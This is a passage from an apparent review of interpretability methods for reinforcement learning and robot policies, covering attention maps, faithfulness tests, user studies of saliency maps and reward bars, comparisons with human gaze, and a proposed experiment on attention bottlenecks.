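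The main patterns also appeared with other saliency methods. The approach needs someone to label the objects in advance, and it can miss relations such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. But it doesn't depend on saliency, so researchers could add up the weights of an attention bottleneck in the same way.

### Maps of robot policies

Some 2026 work on vision-language-action models only shows attention maps, while other work tests them. *DIVA* (2026), which weakens image patches that seem irrelevant to the instruction, shows its maps over whole tasks. Early in a task they cover several candidate objects, and later they concentrate on the object in the gripper and its destination. The object named in the instruction stays bright when there are unfamiliar objects in the scene. These are selected examples, and the pictures alone can't show that the policy would act differently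 if a bright patch changed.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) measures how much of the attention behind an action falls on the target object, and how well the brightest tenth of the attention map's patches overlaps with that object. The overlap depends on the object's size. With 256 patches, the brightest tenth is about 26, so if the target covers ten patches, the overlap can't exceed 10/26, or 38%, even if all ten are bright. A high value would also show only that the map matches what people consider relevant. The study therefore also uses knockouts, which disable part of the network to see what depends on it.

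*ATA* (2026) uses a robot policy's own attention map to mask its camera image, fading the regions that receive little attention. This is meant to improve the policy, but the same masking could test whether the map shows what drives the action. If the policy acts the same with the low-attention regions hidden, its action did not depend on them. If it acts differently, the result is harder to interpret, because the mask itself may also disrupt a policy trained on full images.

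*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) provides the most direct test. It applies many random masks to the policy's visual input, blurring the hidden parts, and builds a saliency map from the effects. It also divides the scene into regions that the task requires and "nuisance" regions, such as wall colours, reflections and distracting objects, and calls any dependence on a nuisance region a "causal hallucination". This makes the claim testable, but the result depends on how people draw the regions. For example, a robot might judge the position of its gripper from a mark on the wall. The policy would then fail in another room, but the mark would still help drive its actions in this one.

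## Whether people understand the agent better

An explanation can be true without being useful. A list of every weight in a policy's network is true, but nobody could predict a move from it. A false explanation can also be useful. Someone who thought the Pong agent followed the ball would have predicted most of its moves, although it actually tracked its opponent's paddle. Tests of faithfulness only compare a map with the policy, so researchers need participants to find out whether the map helps a viewer.

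### Measuring understanding

| Measure | What participants do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict a move before the agent makes it | The rules of the game may give the answer away |
| Better agent | Choose which of two agents plays better | Watching them play may be enough |
| Strategy | Describe how the agent decides, or name what it relies on | The score depends on the researchers' own account of the agent |
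| Fault | Find what made the agent fail, or which agent uses a spurious cue | People who suspect every agent will catch every faulty one |
| Reported trust | Rate statements about the agent | Trust can rise in an agent that doesn't deserve it |

Free-form descriptions are hard to score, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asks people to rank the agent's priorities instead. Reported trust is the only measure without a right answer, and it combines several factors. The questionnaire in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), a study of 45 drivers, covers six factors, including how predictable the system seems and how inclined the person is to trust machines in general.

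### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of four areas at each decision. One group saw saliency maps, which showed how much the agent's forecasts of reward changed when the researchers altered an object. A second group saw reward bars, which split the forecast for each action into types such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

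For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its move and their group's explanation. The predictions therefore tested what people had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the team pooled the groups, the evidence of a benefit was stronger for reward bars (p = 0.012) than for saliency maps (p = 0.086).

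The explanations also seemed to reveal different things. The agent's forecasts wrongly included penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. This is weak evidence that the maps helped, because about half of all participants saw them, and chance alone would put ten or more of the 15 in that group about 15% of the time.

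No explanation reliably improved predictions, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. On three of those decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. When the agent did something counterintuitive, every group usually did no better than guessing.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports on the same 124 people and how much effort the explanations required. Participants who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps. Seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone.

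The tutorial had described saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This may have encouraged participants to read them as a record of what the agent looked at, although the maps measured how sensitive the agent's forecasts were.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), which reports an earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent, also found that saliency maps helped people predict what the agent would do next no better than plain screenshots did. Participants could still read the maps, since they matched them to the right game scenes well above chance.

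Saliency maps may be more useful for finding a fault that is visible on the screen. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team added hint pixels to a game's frames and trained agents that relied on them. The maps helped non-experts spot these agents, since the hints were plainly the wrong thing to focus on.

### Choosing which moments to show

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked whether saliency maps add anything to a good selection of clips. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One, for example, was rewarded only for eating power pills. Each of 133 online participants then watched a short video summary of each agent.

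Some summaries showed moments that come up often in play. Others showed varied moments in which the agent's choice mattered most, meaning it valued its best action well above the second best. Half the participants saw each kind, and half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the video. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They then chose one agent from each pair to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. Huber and colleagues use this choice to measure appropriate trust, which is trust that matches what the agent can do.

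| Summary | Score for naming the important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Common moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Common moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of moments had a clear effect, but the maps did not significantly improve either measure. With common moments, the maps may have made people worse at naming the objects. The team tested only for improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would give about 0.035. Written descriptions of strategy were somewhat better when maps accompanied the important moments (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

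Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, an agent that had not yet learned what was important spread its attention over the screen, and some people thought it was good because it seemed to consider more information. Participants with training in AI chose the better agent more often when they had maps, but each group had only four or five of them.

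### What carries over to bottlenecks

These experiments tested saliency maps of agents without built-in bottlenecks. A bottleneck's map is probably difficult to read in the same ways, since it also shows bright areas that change from frame to frame. The misreading in the pilot studies could be even worse with a bottleneck, because its map is meant to be narrow and some viewers may take narrow attention as a sign of a poor agent.

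The lack of clear benefit may not carry over to displays of ten marked patches, which are simpler than a heat map. With hard attention, viewers can also rely on the guarantee about unmarked patches, as long as they know its limits.

Researchers can show or hide a saliency map without changing the policy, but adding a bottleneck during training also changes the agent. It may behave differently, and people might find it easier or harder to predict even without seeing a map.

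### Comparing maps with human gaze

Another way to judge an agent's map is to compare it with where people look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* for agents trained with PPO on six Atari games. The gaze recordings came from expert players who had time to look at each frame. Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so the team trained a network on the recordings to predict where an expert would look. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.562.

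The correlation between the agents' saliency maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after, increasing along with the agents' scores. Among agents trained with other algorithms, those with higher scores also tended to have more human-like maps.

The team then examined 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like than usual, which suggests that the agent had missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, they were more human-like than usual. In one frame, the agent's map highlighted both Pac-Man and a ghost, as the predicted gaze did, and the agent ran into the ghost. A viewer who took human-like attention as a sign of competence would have trusted the Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest agents more just before they failed.

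An agent can use cues that people ignore, so a saliency map's agreement with human gaze is not evidence that the map is accurate. For one Breakout agent, trained to give distant rewards almost full weight, the map highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at because they can remember it. Gaze is also an incomplete record of human attention, as Guo and colleagues point out, because people can attend to things without looking at them.

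A map can also agree with gaze for reasons unrelated to the task. Maps from Guo and colleagues' untrained networks already correlated positively with gaze. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that even simple maps of the edges in an image, which contain no information about any model's decisions, agreed with human gaze.

Designers can also train a policy to agree with human gaze. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) raised the overlap between a robot policy's attention and human gaze from 19% to 51%. But closer agreement does not always improve performance. In *GazeAct* (2026), the strongest pull towards human gaze lowered a robot's success below the baseline on all four tasks in the comparison. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), shuffling the gaze recordings between training examples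 removed nearly all of a vision-language model's agreement with human gaze, but its accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 55.9% when it was trained on the correct recordings.

Agreement with human attention may still help a viewer. A map that highlights a ghost or a cup is easier to read than one that highlights a patch of wall, and people can quickly notice when a map differs from where they would look. Guo and colleagues suggest using such differences to find frames that researchers should investigate or where a person should step in. A difference is then a reason to run a test, such as removing the object, rather than proof of a fault.

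### Participant studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of driving systems have mostly measured trust. In *What's Happening* (2025), an interface that explained an automated car's actions reduced the share of people who said they distrusted such cars from 47.4% to 14.2%. This doesn't show that people became better at judging when the car was reliable. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes earlier work in which showing a car's uncertainty raised trust in one case and lowered it in another. Showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort.

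Some studies of other agents give people tasks that have right answers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not and asked them to find the cause of an agent's failure. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had 29 people predict an agent's next move before and after reading explanations, and also examined whether false explanations misled them.

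*CausalXRL* (2026) reports high ratings for explanations based on causal diagrams, including 4.63 for helping people understand the agents. All its averages are consistent with only eight raters, and people may think they understand an agent when they don't.

*ReShap* (2026) comes closest to comparing how well people understand agents with and without a bottleneck. Participants use a readable policy to work out an Atari agent's action. They also watch the readable policy and the original play, then rate their trust in each. But the readable policy is a stand-in for the original and wasn't trained with a bottleneck.

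Work on robots often involves no human viewers. *WorldGuide* (2026), for instance, bases a claim of "high interpretability" on pictures of attention weights. *Attune* (2026) studied 12 people watching robots, but it recorded where the people looked, not whether a map of the robot's attention helped them.

None of these studies compares an agent that has an attention bottleneck with an unrestricted agent of equal skill. A limited search of recent preprints found no study that does, though one may exist.

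### An experiment that would test a bottleneck

Such an experiment would need four groups to separate the bottleneck's effect on behaviour from the effect of showing a map. The numbers below are invented and represent the share of moves that people predict correctly.

| Agent | No map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, with a saliency map | 50% | 55% |
| Bottleneck, with its own map | 60% | 70% |

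Of the 20 points between 50% and 70%, ten would come from behaviour that is easier to predict and ten from the bottleneck's map. A study that compared only those two scores might credit the map with all 20. A fifth group could see a false map, taken from a different moment of play. If this group did as well as the people with the real map, the real map's content would not explain their improvement.

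The agents should have equal scores, since people may find a skilled agent easier to predict than a clumsy one. Participants should predict what the agents do in new situations, including some in which the obvious cue and the agent's real cue suggest different moves. In Pong, for example, participants could predict what happens when the opponent becomes invisible. Those who think the agent follows the ball would expect it to play as before.

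To measure how well people find faults, researchers could train half of the agents to rely on a known spurious cue and ask participants which agents have the fault. They would have to count false alarms as well as correct answers. Participants should also trust the sound agents more than the faulty ones, so an attention map that raised trust in both equally would have failed.

The comparison would need more than one agent of each kind. Beylier and colleagues found that agents with similar scores in Breakout can rely on different objects, so a single pair might differ for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck.
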